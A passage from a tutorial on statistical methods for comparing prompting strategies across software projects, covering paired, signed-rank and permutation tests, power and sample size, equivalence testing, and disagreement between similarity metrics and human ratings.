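Here SD is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between the two strategies' scores across projects. In the example r is 0.95, and the variance of the differences is 76.3 + 88.5 − 156.3 = 8.5. A researcher who treated the two rows as unrelated samples would leave out the last term and get 164.8.

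Pairing changes the conclusion. The standard error of the mean difference is √(8.5 ÷ 8) = 1.03 with pairing and √(164.8 ÷ 8) = 4.54 without it. Dividing the mean difference of 4.25 by each standard error gives t-statistics of 4.12 and 0.94, with p-values of 0.0044 and 0.36.

Pairing can't remove variation in the effect itself. Few-shot prompting adds 8 points in project H and takes away 1 in project G, and this variation is part of the 8.5. Pairing also helps only when the two strategies' scores are positively correlated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a negative correlation could make the difference more variable. That is unlikely for two prompts given to the same model on the same commits.

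An early study in language processing, *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000), measured how strongly the successes of different programs correlated on a test set of 748 grammatical relations, such as the subject of a verb. Two programs built on different principles had a median correlation of 0.38 over ten subsets of the relations. Among variants of a single program, which differed in their starting conditions or training data, all 40 correlations were positive and 37 were at least 0.50.

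If the two sets of scores have equal standard deviations, treating them as independent inflates the estimated standard deviation of their difference by a factor of 1 ÷ √(1 − r), where r is their correlation. Yeh gives factors of 1.27 for a correlation of 0.38, 1.41 for 0.50 and 2.24 for 0.80. At 0.80, a new method would need more than twice the improvement to look equally significant. Two prompts for one model are more like variants of a single program than two different programs, so the inflation is probably closer to the upper end of this range.

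Researchers who ignore the pairing usually miss real differences, and they find false ones if they ignore the clustering of commits within projects. The two errors don't reliably cancel out. Yeh recognized that the recommended tests still assume independent test items, and left dependence among items as an open problem.

### The signed-rank test by hand

Wilcoxon's signed-rank test uses the direction of each difference and its place in the order of sizes:

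1. Arrange the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and give the smallest rank 1. In the example, G's loss of 1 point gets rank 1, E's gain of 2 gets rank 2, and so on up to H's gain of 8, which gets rank 8.
2. Add up the ranks of the gains: 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 35.
3. Add up the ranks of the losses, which gives 1. The two sums always total n(n + 1) ÷ 2, or 36 for eight projects.
4. Count how many ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the eight ranks give a result at least as lopsided.

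If the strategies are interchangeable, each of the 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs is equally likely. The sum for losses is 1 or less in only two of them, the pattern with no losses and the pattern with a loss only at rank 1. Two mirror-image patterns favour zero-shot prompting just as strongly, so the exact two-sided p-value is 4 ÷ 256, or 0.016.

The sign test counts only each strategy's wins. Eighteen of the 256 patterns have at least seven signs in the same direction, so p is 18 ÷ 256, or 0.070. The paired t-test above gives p = 0.0044. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the difference is significant in two of the tests but not in the sign test.

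The tests differ because they use different amounts of information. The sign test treats G's loss of 1 point the same as a loss of 20. The signed-rank test gives this loss, the only one, little weight because it is the smallest difference. The t-test uses the actual sizes of the differences and also assumes that they come from a normal distribution. This assumption allows such a small p-value, whereas the signed-rank test can't go below 2 ÷ 256 = 0.0078 with eight projects. Demšar points out that the t-test most needs normality when samples are small, but such samples are too small for tests of normality to detect a problem.

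The t-test is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose few-shot prompting gained 30 points in project H instead of 8. The average gain rises to 7 points, but the t-test's p-value also rises, from 0.0044 to 0.079, because the outlier increases the estimated standard deviation more than the mean. The signed-rank test's p-value stays at 0.016 because H already had the highest rank.

Researchers who use printed tables should check them against an exact calculation. Demšar lists seven wins out of eight as significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided sign test, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.070. The result is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.035). A worked example in the same paper also counts 11 wins out of 14 as significant, although the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057.

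Demšar objects to running a separate test within each project and counting only the significant wins, as some researchers do, because this can discard evidence. In Demšar's thought experiment, one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Chance could explain any single win, but it could hardly explain all of them.

### The same projects on two more metrics

The researcher also scores the messages with BERTScore and sentence cosine similarity. These are the paired differences, again multiplied by 100:

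| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Sentence cosine | −1.0 | +2.0 | −3.0 | +0.5 | −4.0 | +1.5 | −2.5 | +3.5 |

For BERTScore, the losses in projects C and G have ranks 2 and 3, so the rank sums are 31 for gains and 5 for losses. Ten of the 256 possible sign patterns give a loss sum of 5 or less, so the two-sided p is 20 ÷ 256, or 0.078. For sentence cosine, the rank sums are 15 for gains and 21 for losses, and p is 0.74.

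| Metric | Sign test | Signed-rank test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.070 | 0.016 | 0.0044 |
| BERTScore | 0.289 | 0.078 | 0.061 |
| Sentence cosine | 1.000 | 0.742 | 0.703 |

BERTScore has a larger p-value than ROUGE-L because its losses are larger relative to its gains. Its narrow scale doesn't explain the difference, since rescaling has no effect on a paired test.

### What the signed-rank test assumes

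The signed-rank test assumes that the projects are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric around zero, so a gain of 5 points is as likely as a loss of 5. This symmetry holds if the two strategies are interchangeable, because swapping their labels changes only the signs of the differences.

The signed-rank test has to assume that the differences are symmetric if the null hypothesis is only that the median difference is zero. Suppose few-shot prompting loses slightly in 12 projects and gains a lot in 12 others. Half the differences fall on each side of zero, so the sign test gives p = 1. But the losses have ranks 1 to 12 and the gains have ranks 13 to 24, with sums of 78 and 222, and the signed-rank p-value is about 0.04. The strategies aren't interchangeable, but it would be wrong to report that few-shot prompting wins in most projects. Textbooks that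 call the signed-rank test a test of medians are therefore right only when the differences are symmetric.

The test is better described as measuring whether averages of pairs of differences tend to fall on one side of zero. Eight projects form 36 pairs, counting each project paired with itself, and each pair gives one average of its two differences. For ROUGE-L, 35 averages are positive and one is negative, and these counts equal the rank sums.

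The signed-rank test also assumes that differences from different projects can be ranked by size. An increase of 6 ROUGE-L points may come from one extra matching word in a project with short messages and from several in a project with long ones. The signed-rank test requires only that 6 points be a larger improvement than 4, whereas the t-test treats it as one and a half times as large. The sign test doesn't compare sizes.

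When two differences have the same size, they are tied, and each gets the average of the ranks they would have occupied. Software should then count sign patterns for the actual ranks instead of using a standard table. Demšar advises against rounding scores to one or two decimals before the test, because rounding creates ties and weakens the test.

Differences of exactly zero are a bigger problem, especially for tests on individual commits, because unsmoothed BLEU-4 often gives both strategies a score of zero on short messages. Wilcoxon's original method drops these items. Demšar keeps them and divides their ranks equally between gains and losses.

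How the test treats zero differences can decide its outcome. Suppose that 100 independent commits give 90 differences of zero, nine gains and one loss, and that the loss is the smallest of the ten nonzero differences. Dropping the zeros gives p = 4 ÷ 1,024, or 0.004. Keeping them and dividing their ranks equally between gains and losses gives p = 0.18 with the usual normal approximation. Dropping the zeros is valid for testing which strategy is better when the two differ, because the zeros contain no information about that. The zeros do show that the strategies rarely differ, so the researcher should report that 90 of the 100 commits were ties.

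### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

A permutation test applies the idea of interchangeable labels to any summary of the data, such as the mean difference:

1. Calculate the mean difference.
2. Swap the two strategies' labels in some of the projects, which reverses the signs of their differences, and recalculate the mean.
3. Do this for all 256 combinations of swaps.
4. Find the share of combinations in which the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

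For ROUGE-L this share is 4 ÷ 256, the same as the signed-rank p-value. The two match here because the differences in the invented data have sizes 1 to 8, which are also their ranks. The permutation test uses the actual sizes without assuming a normal distribution, so with real data its p-value usually differs a little from the signed-rank one. If the gain in project H were 30 points, the permutation p-value would still be 0.016.

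With 30 projects there are over a billion combinations, so software samples t of them at random. If c of those are at least as extreme as the data, the p-value is (c + 1) ÷ (t + 1). To support a claim about projects in general, each swap must exchange all of a project's commits together.

Permutation tests are especially useful for scores that are not averages over items. Yeh uses the example of precision, the share of a program's answers that are correct. One program had 47 correct and 48 wrong answers, a precision of 49%, and the other had 25 correct and 14 wrong, or 64%. A chi-squared test, which assumes that the two programs' results are independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20. Yeh then took the 86 answers that only one program had found and randomly reassigned them between the programs 1,048,576 times, recalculating both precisions each time. This test gave a two-sided p-value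 below 0.04.

The signed-rank test also can't handle corpus-level BLEU, because the test needs a separate difference for each project and corpus-level BLEU gives only one score for the whole corpus. A researcher can instead swap the two strategies' texts in randomly chosen projects and recalculate both BLEU scores.

The cluster bootstrap, by contrast, resamples whole projects without assuming the null hypothesis. The percentile bootstrap is a version that uses the middle 95% of the resampled results as its interval. It works for almost any score, but for the mean of eight projects its interval is about 22% narrower than the t-test's.

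Dror and Reichart (2018), in *Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks*, recommend paired bootstrap or paired permutation tests for BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr. They don't recommend a t-test for these metrics because they consider a normal distribution unlikely. They warn that the bootstrap needs data that represent the whole population and are numerous enough to cover many kinds of case. Eight projects are unlikely to meet that condition. The permutation test doesn't need to meet it to give a valid p-value, but a result from eight unusual projects is still weak evidence about others.

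### Three or more strategies

Ren and colleagues compared four prompts, and testing every pair would take six tests for each metric. Friedman's test provides a single test of whether any of the strategies differ. It ranks the k strategies within each of N projects, from 1 for the best to k for the worst, and then compares their average ranks Rⱼ:

χ² = (12N ÷ (k(k + 1))) × (Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)² ÷ 4)

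If all the strategies were interchangeable, every average rank would be close to (k + 1) ÷ 2 and the statistic would be close to k − 1, its expected value. Demšar recommends a correction by Iman and Davenport, because the original test rejects too rarely:

F = (N − 1)χ² ÷ (N(k − 1) − χ²)

For example, Demšar compares four versions of a program that learns decision trees on 14 data sets. The standard version had an average rank of 3.14, and the three versions with tuned settings had average ranks of 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96. These ranks give χ² = 9.28 and F = 3.69. F is above its critical value of 2.85 at the 0.05 level, so at least some versions differ.

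Friedman's test can show that some versions differ, but not which ones. A common follow-up, the Nemenyi test, compares all pairs. In Demšar's example, Friedman's test was significant, but no pair passed the Nemenyi test, because two average ranks had to differ by 1.25 and the largest gap was 1.18. Demšar would conclude only that some versions differ. With only the three comparisons against the standard version, the threshold fell to 1.16 and one tuned version passed. A researcher who wants to know whether new prompts improve on a baseline should therefore plan only comparisons with that baseline.

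Another weakness of follow-up tests based on average ranks is that the comparison between two strategies depends on the others in the study. In the ROUGE-L example, few-shot prompting beats zero-shot prompting in seven of eight projects. If a third strategy comes last in every project, few-shot and zero-shot prompting have average ranks of 1.125 and 1.875, a gap of 0.75. If the third strategy always falls between them, the gap is 1.50. The Nemenyi threshold for three strategies and eight projects is 1.17, so only the second gap is significant, even though the few-shot and zero-shot scores are the same in both cases.

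*Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) questions these tests and says that researchers need to control the family-wise error rate whichever pairwise test they use. Unlike a mean-ranks test, a signed-rank test on each planned pair uses only the scores of the two strategies being compared, though it still needs this correction. It also takes into account how the size of the difference varies between projects, which Friedman's test ignores. With only two strategies, Friedman's test reduces to the sign test.

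### How large is the difference?

The simplest effect size is the mean difference with its confidence interval:

mean ± t* × SD ÷ √n

For eight projects and 95% confidence, t* is 2.365. For ROUGE-L the interval is 4.25 ± 2.44, or 1.8 to 6.7 points.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate goes naturally with the signed-rank test. It is the median of the 36 pair averages described above, which for ROUGE-L is 4.5 points. With eight projects, the confidence interval runs from the fourth smallest to the fourth largest of these averages, here 1.5 to 7.0 points. Its exact confidence level is 96% if the differences are symmetric around a common value.

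The matched-pairs rank correlation expresses consistency on a scale from −1 to 1:

(rank sum of gains − rank sum of losses) ÷ total rank sum

For ROUGE-L, the coefficient is (35 − 1) ÷ 36 = 0.94. It would be 1 if few-shot prompting scored higher in every project, even by only a hundredth of a point, so it can't replace an estimate of the difference in the metric's own units.

| Metric | Mean difference (95% interval) | Hodges–Lehmann estimate (96% interval) | Rank correlation |
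|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 4.25 (1.8 to 6.7) | 4.50 (1.5 to 7.0) | 0.94 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 (−0.02 to 0.67) | 0.33 (−0.10 to 0.70) | 0.72 |
| Sentence cosine | −0.38 (−2.6 to 1.9) | −0.38 (−3.0 to 2.0) | −0.17 |

The sentence-cosine interval shows that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.9, so a p-value of 0.74 is not evidence that the two strategies are equal.

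Some studies report the mean difference in standard deviations, and the result depends on which standard deviation they use. The ROUGE-L gain is 1.46 standard deviations of the paired differences, which measures how consistent the gain is across projects. The same gain is only 0.47 standard deviations of the original scores, which measures its size relative to the ordinary variation between projects.

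The Mann–Whitney test and its associated effect size, Cliff's delta, are for two unrelated groups. They compare every few-shot score with every zero-shot score, giving 64 comparisons for eight projects. Few-shot prompting scores higher in 41 and lower in 23, so Cliff's delta is (41 − 23) ÷ 64 = 0.28, and the exact Mann–Whitney p-value is 0.38. Of the 64 comparisons, 56 involve two different projects, such as few-shot prompting in E against zero-shot prompting in G. Shuffling the few-shot scores among the projects would change neither result, because both methods ignore the pairing and so lose the precision it provides.

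The test and the interval should also concern the same quantity. In the version of the data where H gains 30 points, the signed-rank p-value is 0.016, but the t-interval for the mean runs from −1.0 to 15.0, which includes zero. Both results are correct, because the gains are consistent but the average gain is very uncertain. A researcher can avoid confusing readers by reporting the signed-rank test with the Hodges–Lehmann interval, or the t-test with the t-interval.

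### Which methods hold up in small samples

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested these methods by simulation. The simulated scores included yes-or-no results, five-point ratings and continuous scores between 0 and 1, the category to which BLEU belongs. Some distributions were deliberately awkward, with many scores at zero or in two separate clusters. For each method, Arawjo measured how often it found a difference where none existed and how often it detected a real one. These are results for continuous scores at a nominal 5% level:

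| Test | False positives, 20 items | False positives, 100 items | Real differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | 4.8% | 5.1% | 53.7% |
| Paired t | 4.9% | 5.2% | 54.2% |
| Permutation | 5.0% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| Sign | 2.8% | 3.9% | 43.9% |
| Bootstrap | 7.0% | 5.5% | 58.1% |

The signed-rank, t and permutation tests are practically equivalent here. The sign test misses more real differences, and the bootstrap detects more, partly because it rejects the null hypothesis too easily. Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test for continuous scores because it is slightly more cautious in small samples, does not assume normality and is familiar. The t-test did well despite the awkward distributions, so Dror and Reichart seem too reluctant to use it for averages of item scores. Their objection is stronger for corpus-level scores.

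The bootstrap did worst on confidence intervals. The table gives the share of samples in which a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference:

| Interval | Continuous, 15 items | Continuous, 100 items | Yes-or-no, 15 items | Yes-or-no, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 91.7% | 94.5% | 62.9% | 88.6% |
| BCa bootstrap | 91.1% | 94.5% | 55.1% | 85.6% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 95.3% | 96.2% | 68.4% | 91.5% |
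| Ordinary t | 94.9% | 95.0% | – | – |

The BCa bootstrap corrects for bias and skewness, and the smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to each draw. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. For continuous scores, Arawjo instead recommends a t-interval calculated after a transformation that keeps it within the range of possible values. This interval contained the true difference in 95.1% of samples of 15.

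The advice is sound, but the table shows that it matters much more for yes-or-no results than for similarity scores. With 30 continuous differences, the percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true value 93.5% of the time, so they were somewhat too short but still usable. Bowyer and colleagues, who also simulated yes-or-no results, likewise found that bootstrap and normal-approximation intervals contain the true value too rarely in small samples.

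One of Arawjo's demonstrations compares eight prompts, including few-shot and chain-of-thought versions, for sorting customer-support messages with a small model. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 messages from the full set of 120. Choosing the prompt with the highest average led to an inferior prompt in 43% of draws. Checking whether the prompts' separate error bars overlapped did not help, because this method ignores the pairing and the bars separated in only 0.1% of cases. Percentile-bootstrap intervals for the paired differences were too narrow and contained the true difference 88% of the time, while BCa intervals contained it 82% of the time.

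These results conflict with some current guidance. In software-engineering guidelines last revised in June 2026, Baltes and colleagues list the Mann–Whitney test, McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes and bootstrap-based comparisons as suitable choices. Arawjo, who published the simulations in September, criticizes the guidelines' suggestion of the bootstrap for small samples.

The guidelines cover many kinds of study, and the three methods they list suit different ones. The Mann–Whitney test is for separate groups, such as repeated runs of two tools on a single task. McNemar's test is paired, and its exact version amounts to a sign test on the items where the two strategies disagree. The bootstrap works well for hundreds of independent items. But applying the Mann–Whitney test to the eight projects would give p = 0.38 instead of 0.016.

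The simulations also have limits for comparisons across projects. The simulated items are independent of one another, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so eight projects would be too few.

With so few projects, the exact signed-rank and permutation tests have an advantage over the t-test because their false-positive rates follow from counting sign patterns. For eight projects with no ties, the signed-rank p-value is below 0.05 only when the smaller rank sum is 3 or less. If the strategies are interchangeable, this happens in 10 of the 256 possible sign patterns, or 3.9% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores.

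## How many projects does a study need?

A two-sided signed-rank test on five projects can never reach the 0.05 level, whatever the scores. Suppose few-shot prompting beats zero-shot prompting by 20 points in all five. Only two of the 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, all gains and all losses, are this extreme, so the exact p-value is 2 ÷ 32, or 0.0625. With n projects and no zero differences, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

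2 ÷ 2ⁿ

| Projects | Smallest p-value | Largest rank sum for losses that is still significant at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 8 |

The last column follows Durham University's *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test*, which has no two-tailed 5% entry for five pairs. With six projects, even one tiny loss rules out significance.

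Researchers do run tests that can't reach significance. *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction* compares models with signed-rank tests over five splits of the data and finds no significant differences. The paper acknowledges that no comparison could have been significant, but still takes the result as confirmation that the differences lie within sampling variation. The result can't confirm that, because the tests would have been non-significant however large the differences were.

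Correcting for several tests raises the minimum further. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. *Effects of spaced k-mers on alignment-free genotyping*, a genetics paper, has nine pairs and 24 tests, so its smallest possible corrected p-value is about 0.09. The paper therefore reports uncorrected p-values. With five metrics and the same correction, a prompting study needs at least eight projects, all favouring the same strategy, for a significant result.

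### Power and sample size

A study also needs enough power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. Suppose few-shot prompting scores higher in 80% of all projects. A signed-rank test on six projects detects this only if few-shot prompting scores higher in all six, which has a probability of 0.8⁶, or 26%. If it scores higher in 90% of all projects, the power is still only 53%.

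For larger samples, the calculation starts from the standardized difference:

d = mean difference ÷ standard deviation of the project differences

The standard error of the mean is 1/√n standard deviations, so the true difference lies d√n standard errors from zero. An estimate is significant at the 0.05 level if it is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that threshold, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. This gives d√n = 2.80, and therefore

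n ≈ 7.85 ÷ d²

The formula uses the normal distribution, but the t-test estimates the standard deviation from the same few projects, which raises the number of projects needed by about two. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives 34 pairs for d = 0.5 after this correction.

| d | Projects by the formula | Projects for a t-test |
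|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 197 | 199 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 10 |

The signed-rank test needs about 5% more projects than the t-test if the differences are normally distributed. A Bonferroni correction for five metrics raises the required number by about half. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which evaluates language models as substitutes for survey respondents, 100 pairs are enough to detect a d of 0.28 without correction. Correcting for all pairwise comparisons among 37 models raises the smallest detectable d to 0.48, and detecting 0.28 would then take nearly three times as many pairs.

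The effect size, d, is the hardest input to choose. Halving it quadruples the number of projects needed, so an optimistic guess leaves the study with too few. A study planned for d = 0.5 has only about 40% power if the true value is 0.3. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and using a pilot study to estimate the variability but not the effect. They also recommend treating published effects as upper bounds.

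The unit in the power calculation has to match the unit in the significance test. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit program files, shows the problem with a mismatch. Its pilot found a mean difference of 0.119 with a standard deviation of 0.309, so the study needed 55 pairs per model. But it ran each of 36 tasks 13 times, and the repeats were so alike that the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, 13 repeats provide barely more information than one. The researchers changed the unit of analysis to the task and acknowledged that no power calculation supported using 36 tasks.

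### More items per project

Extra commits from each project lower the number of projects needed, but only up to a point. In the earlier BLEU example, with a mean gain of 2 points and variances of 20 between projects and 80 within them, these are the numbers needed for 80% power:

| Commits per project | Projects | Commits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 199 |
| 5 | 73 | 365 |
| 10 | 57 | 570 |
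| 30 | 47 | 1,410 |
| 100 | 43 | 4,300 |
| Unlimited | 42 | – |

Sampling ten commits per project instead of one reduces the number of projects needed by 142. Increasing the sample from 30 to 100 commits per project reduces it by only four and requires 2,890 more commits in total. If commits are easy to collect and projects are hard to find, 10 to 30 commits per project is a reasonable range for these variances.

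A study with ten projects can't escape the problem by collecting more commits. Its power is about 22% with 30 commits per project and 24% with an unlimited number. Medical researchers face the same ceiling when they assign whole clinics to a treatment. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters per group can't reach 80% power for an effect of 0.50 standard deviations if the correlation within clusters exceeds 0.079, even with infinitely many patients. For paired differences, the corresponding minimum number of projects is roughly

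7.85 × r ÷ (mean difference ÷ standard deviation of the item differences)²

where r is the correlation between differences from the same project. In the BLEU example this is 7.85 × 0.2 ÷ 0.2², or about 39 before the small-sample correction.

These formulas assume that all projects have the same number of commits. For less regular designs, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulation. Adapted to projects, it works like this:

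1. Assume a true mean difference, the variances between and within projects, and the number of commits in each project.
2. Generate artificial differences from these assumptions.
3. Run the planned test, including any averaging within projects.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the result is significant in the right direction.

The resulting share is the power. Since the assumptions are guesses, it is sensible to repeat the simulation with smaller effects and larger variances.

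### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the differences that a study finds. Card and colleagues give the example of a new model that is truly 2 percentage points more accurate than an old one, where the two models agree on 90% of test items. With 500 items, the power is about 25%. The observed difference must reach about 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant result in the new model's favour overstates its advantage. On average, significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

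The same happens with ten projects in the BLEU example. The standard error is 1.51 points, so a difference usually has to reach about 3.4 points to be significant, although the true gain is only 2 points. If only the significant studies are published, readers will think few-shot prompting works much better than it does. A researcher who plans a new study around the published figure will then include too few projects and probably find no significant difference.

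In 2020, Card and colleagues found that several popular benchmarks were too small to reliably detect the improvements researchers reported on them. On MRPC, a test with 1,725 sentence pairs, a new model would have needed a lead of about 1.62 points for 80% power, while the average reported improvement was 0.63. For machine translation, they estimated that 2,000 sentences give about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point. That estimate doesn't apply to 2,000 commits from a few projects, because they treated the sentences as independent observations.

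They also warn against calculating power after the study from the observed difference, because the result adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a difference with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, whatever the study's real power was.

### Close competitors in recent evaluations

Three papers from 2026 examine how well evaluations can distinguish between language models that perform similarly. Two score answers as right or wrong, and the third measures how consistently models describe a prompt's structure. Their percentages therefore don't apply directly to similarity scores for commit messages, but the required sample size depends on the size and variability of the difference in the same way.

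In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared five open models on four tests from a public leaderboard, which gives 40 pairs. A pair is unresolved if the test has too few questions for 80% power to detect a gap of the observed size. Eleven pairs were unresolved: all seven with a gap of 2 percentage points or less, four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points, and none with a larger gap.

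This standard is stricter than significance, because the observed gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. On one test with 10,042 questions, a gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049, but the test had only about half the questions required. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, the measure adds no information to the p-value. Its main use is for deciding how large to make a test.

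Clustering made the problem worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, four of the nine comparisons between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved. When Kotawala allowed for the similarity of differences within a subject, six were unresolved. One of the newly unresolved pairs had a gap of 6.61 points. At first, 432 questions seemed enough to resolve it, but one model's lead was concentrated in certain subjects, which raised the requirement to 13,621. The formula for the minimum number of projects gives at least 15 or 16 subjects for this comparison, so even unlimited questions from 14 subjects would not be enough. The same difficulty arises when a prompt helps greatly in a few projects and hardly at all in others.

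Choosing the best of many prompts is harder than comparing two. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested 20 prompts with three models on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task, they drew five random sets of questions and noted which prompt came first in each set. The most frequent winner came first in 20 to 60% of the sets, whether each set had 50 or 200 questions.

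The rest of the ranking did become more stable. The rank correlation between sets, averaged over the six combinations, rose from 0.53 to 0.79. Using more questions made it easier to tell good prompts from bad ones, but not the best from the nearly best. Five sets per combination give only a rough estimate, and 20% is the lowest possible value because it means every set had a different winner. Still, the result is a good reason to report a group of leading prompts instead of a single winner.

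*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (September 2026) found a similar pattern in its self-audit, with far less data. It ranked eight models using 3 to 22 prompts each, then resampled the prompts to see how often each model kept its rank. The top two models kept their ranks in 68% of resamples each, the middle four in only 27 to 48%, and the bottom two in 86% and 99%. The data were therefore enough to identify the worst model but not the best. Keeping an exact rank is a strict test, because a model that moves one place may still be clearly better than most others. The top-ranked model also had only three prompts, so its position was especially uncertain.

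### Showing that a difference is negligible

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two prompting strategies perform equally well. With 22% power, a study of ten projects misses a real 2-point gain 78% of the time, so a p-value above 0.05 is only weak evidence that there is no gain. Researchers often overlook this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them that conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

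No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference of practical interest, Δ. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a true difference of −Δ or lower and one of +Δ or higher:

t₁ = (mean difference + Δ) ÷ standard error

t₂ = (mean difference − Δ) ÷ standard error

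If t₁ is significantly above zero and t₂ significantly below zero, each at the 0.05 level, the strategies are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

Combined with the ordinary test, this gives four possible outcomes. Here Δ is 1 point. The last row is the sentence-cosine result from the eight projects, and the other rows are invented:

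| 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.6 | No meaningful difference |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.15 to 0.65 | A real but negligible difference |
| 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 3.3 | A real difference, possibly negligible |
| −2.6 to 1.9 | −2.2 to 1.4 | Undetermined |

The conclusion depends on Δ, so the researcher has to set Δ before seeing the scores. If there is no theoretical or practical basis for a value, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect, but in a small study, a large difference could then count as negligible. For similarity metrics, human judgments provide a better basis. Roy and colleagues found that differences below two points did not reliably reflect better code summaries, so Δ = 2 would be defensible for similar texts and metrics.

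Showing that two strategies are equivalent takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size with an ordinary test. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires about 8.56 ÷ Δ² projects, where Δ is the equivalence bound in standard deviations. That is 35 projects for a bound of 0.5 and 96 for a bound of 0.3. In the BLEU example with 30 commits per project, showing that two strategies differ by less than 2 points would take about 49 projects, and less than 1 point would take about 195. If the true difference is small but not zero, the study needs more projects.

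### When only a few projects are available

Researchers can't always add projects. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* describes medical trials limited by the number of practices willing to take part. A prompting study may need projects with linked bug reports, informative references and a suitable licence, and only a handful may qualify.

Such a study can still report the mean difference and its interval without a test. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, requires this for single subject areas, which have 30 to 40 pairs each. Its software labels any group below 25 pairs "insufficient sample". The protocol calculates in advance how large an effect must be to be detected, and tests its main hypotheses only on data pooled across subject areas. The calculation also led the researchers to increase one set of prompts from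 30 pairs to 50, because 30 could have revealed only extreme differences.

The other option is to limit the claim to the projects in the study. In the BLEU example, a test on the 300 commits from ten projects then has about 97% power to detect the 2-point gain, compared with 22% for a claim about projects in general.

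## Can the choice of metric change which strategy wins?

It can, and in one study it turned an entire ranking upside down. Sun, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked four language models to describe functions in one sentence each. They gave every model four examples in the prompt and tested 50 functions each from Java, Python and C. Fifteen volunteers rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them, or which summary was the programmer's own comment. The models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the same metrics:

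| Author of the summary | Java BLEU | Java METEOR | Java rating | Python BLEU | Python METEOR | Python rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarChat-β | 18.95 | 18.19 | 3.18 | 18.35 | 17.62 | 3.14 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 13.00 | 17.90 | 3.93 | 16.04 | 21.64 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.49 | 16.74 | 4.00 | 11.95 | 19.14 | 4.16 |
| GPT-4 | 9.46 | 17.02 | 4.17 | 14.07 | 20.87 | 4.06 |
| Programmer | – | – | 3.19 | – | – | 3.56 |

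In all three languages, BLEU and ROUGE-L rank the four models in exactly the opposite order from the volunteers. The exact reversal may be partly luck, because a few of the gaps are tiny, such as 3.93 against 4.00 on Java. The result for StarChat-β is harder to dismiss, because it came first on BLEU and last in the ratings in every language.

The metrics also rank the models differently. On Python and C, StarChat-β has the highest BLEU score but the lowest METEOR score. METEOR gives more weight to recall, so extra detail lowers METEOR scores less than BLEU scores. Two researchers with the same texts could therefore recommend different models depending on which metric they reported.

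Averaging doesn't remove this kind of bias. The rank correlation between average BLEU scores and average human ratings is −1 here, even though system averages usually agree with human ratings better than single scores do.

Part of the bias comes from the references, which are the programmers' own comments. These averaged only 3.05 to 3.56, 0.5 to 1.2 points below GPT-4's summaries, so a model could lose BLEU points by writing a better summary than the reference.

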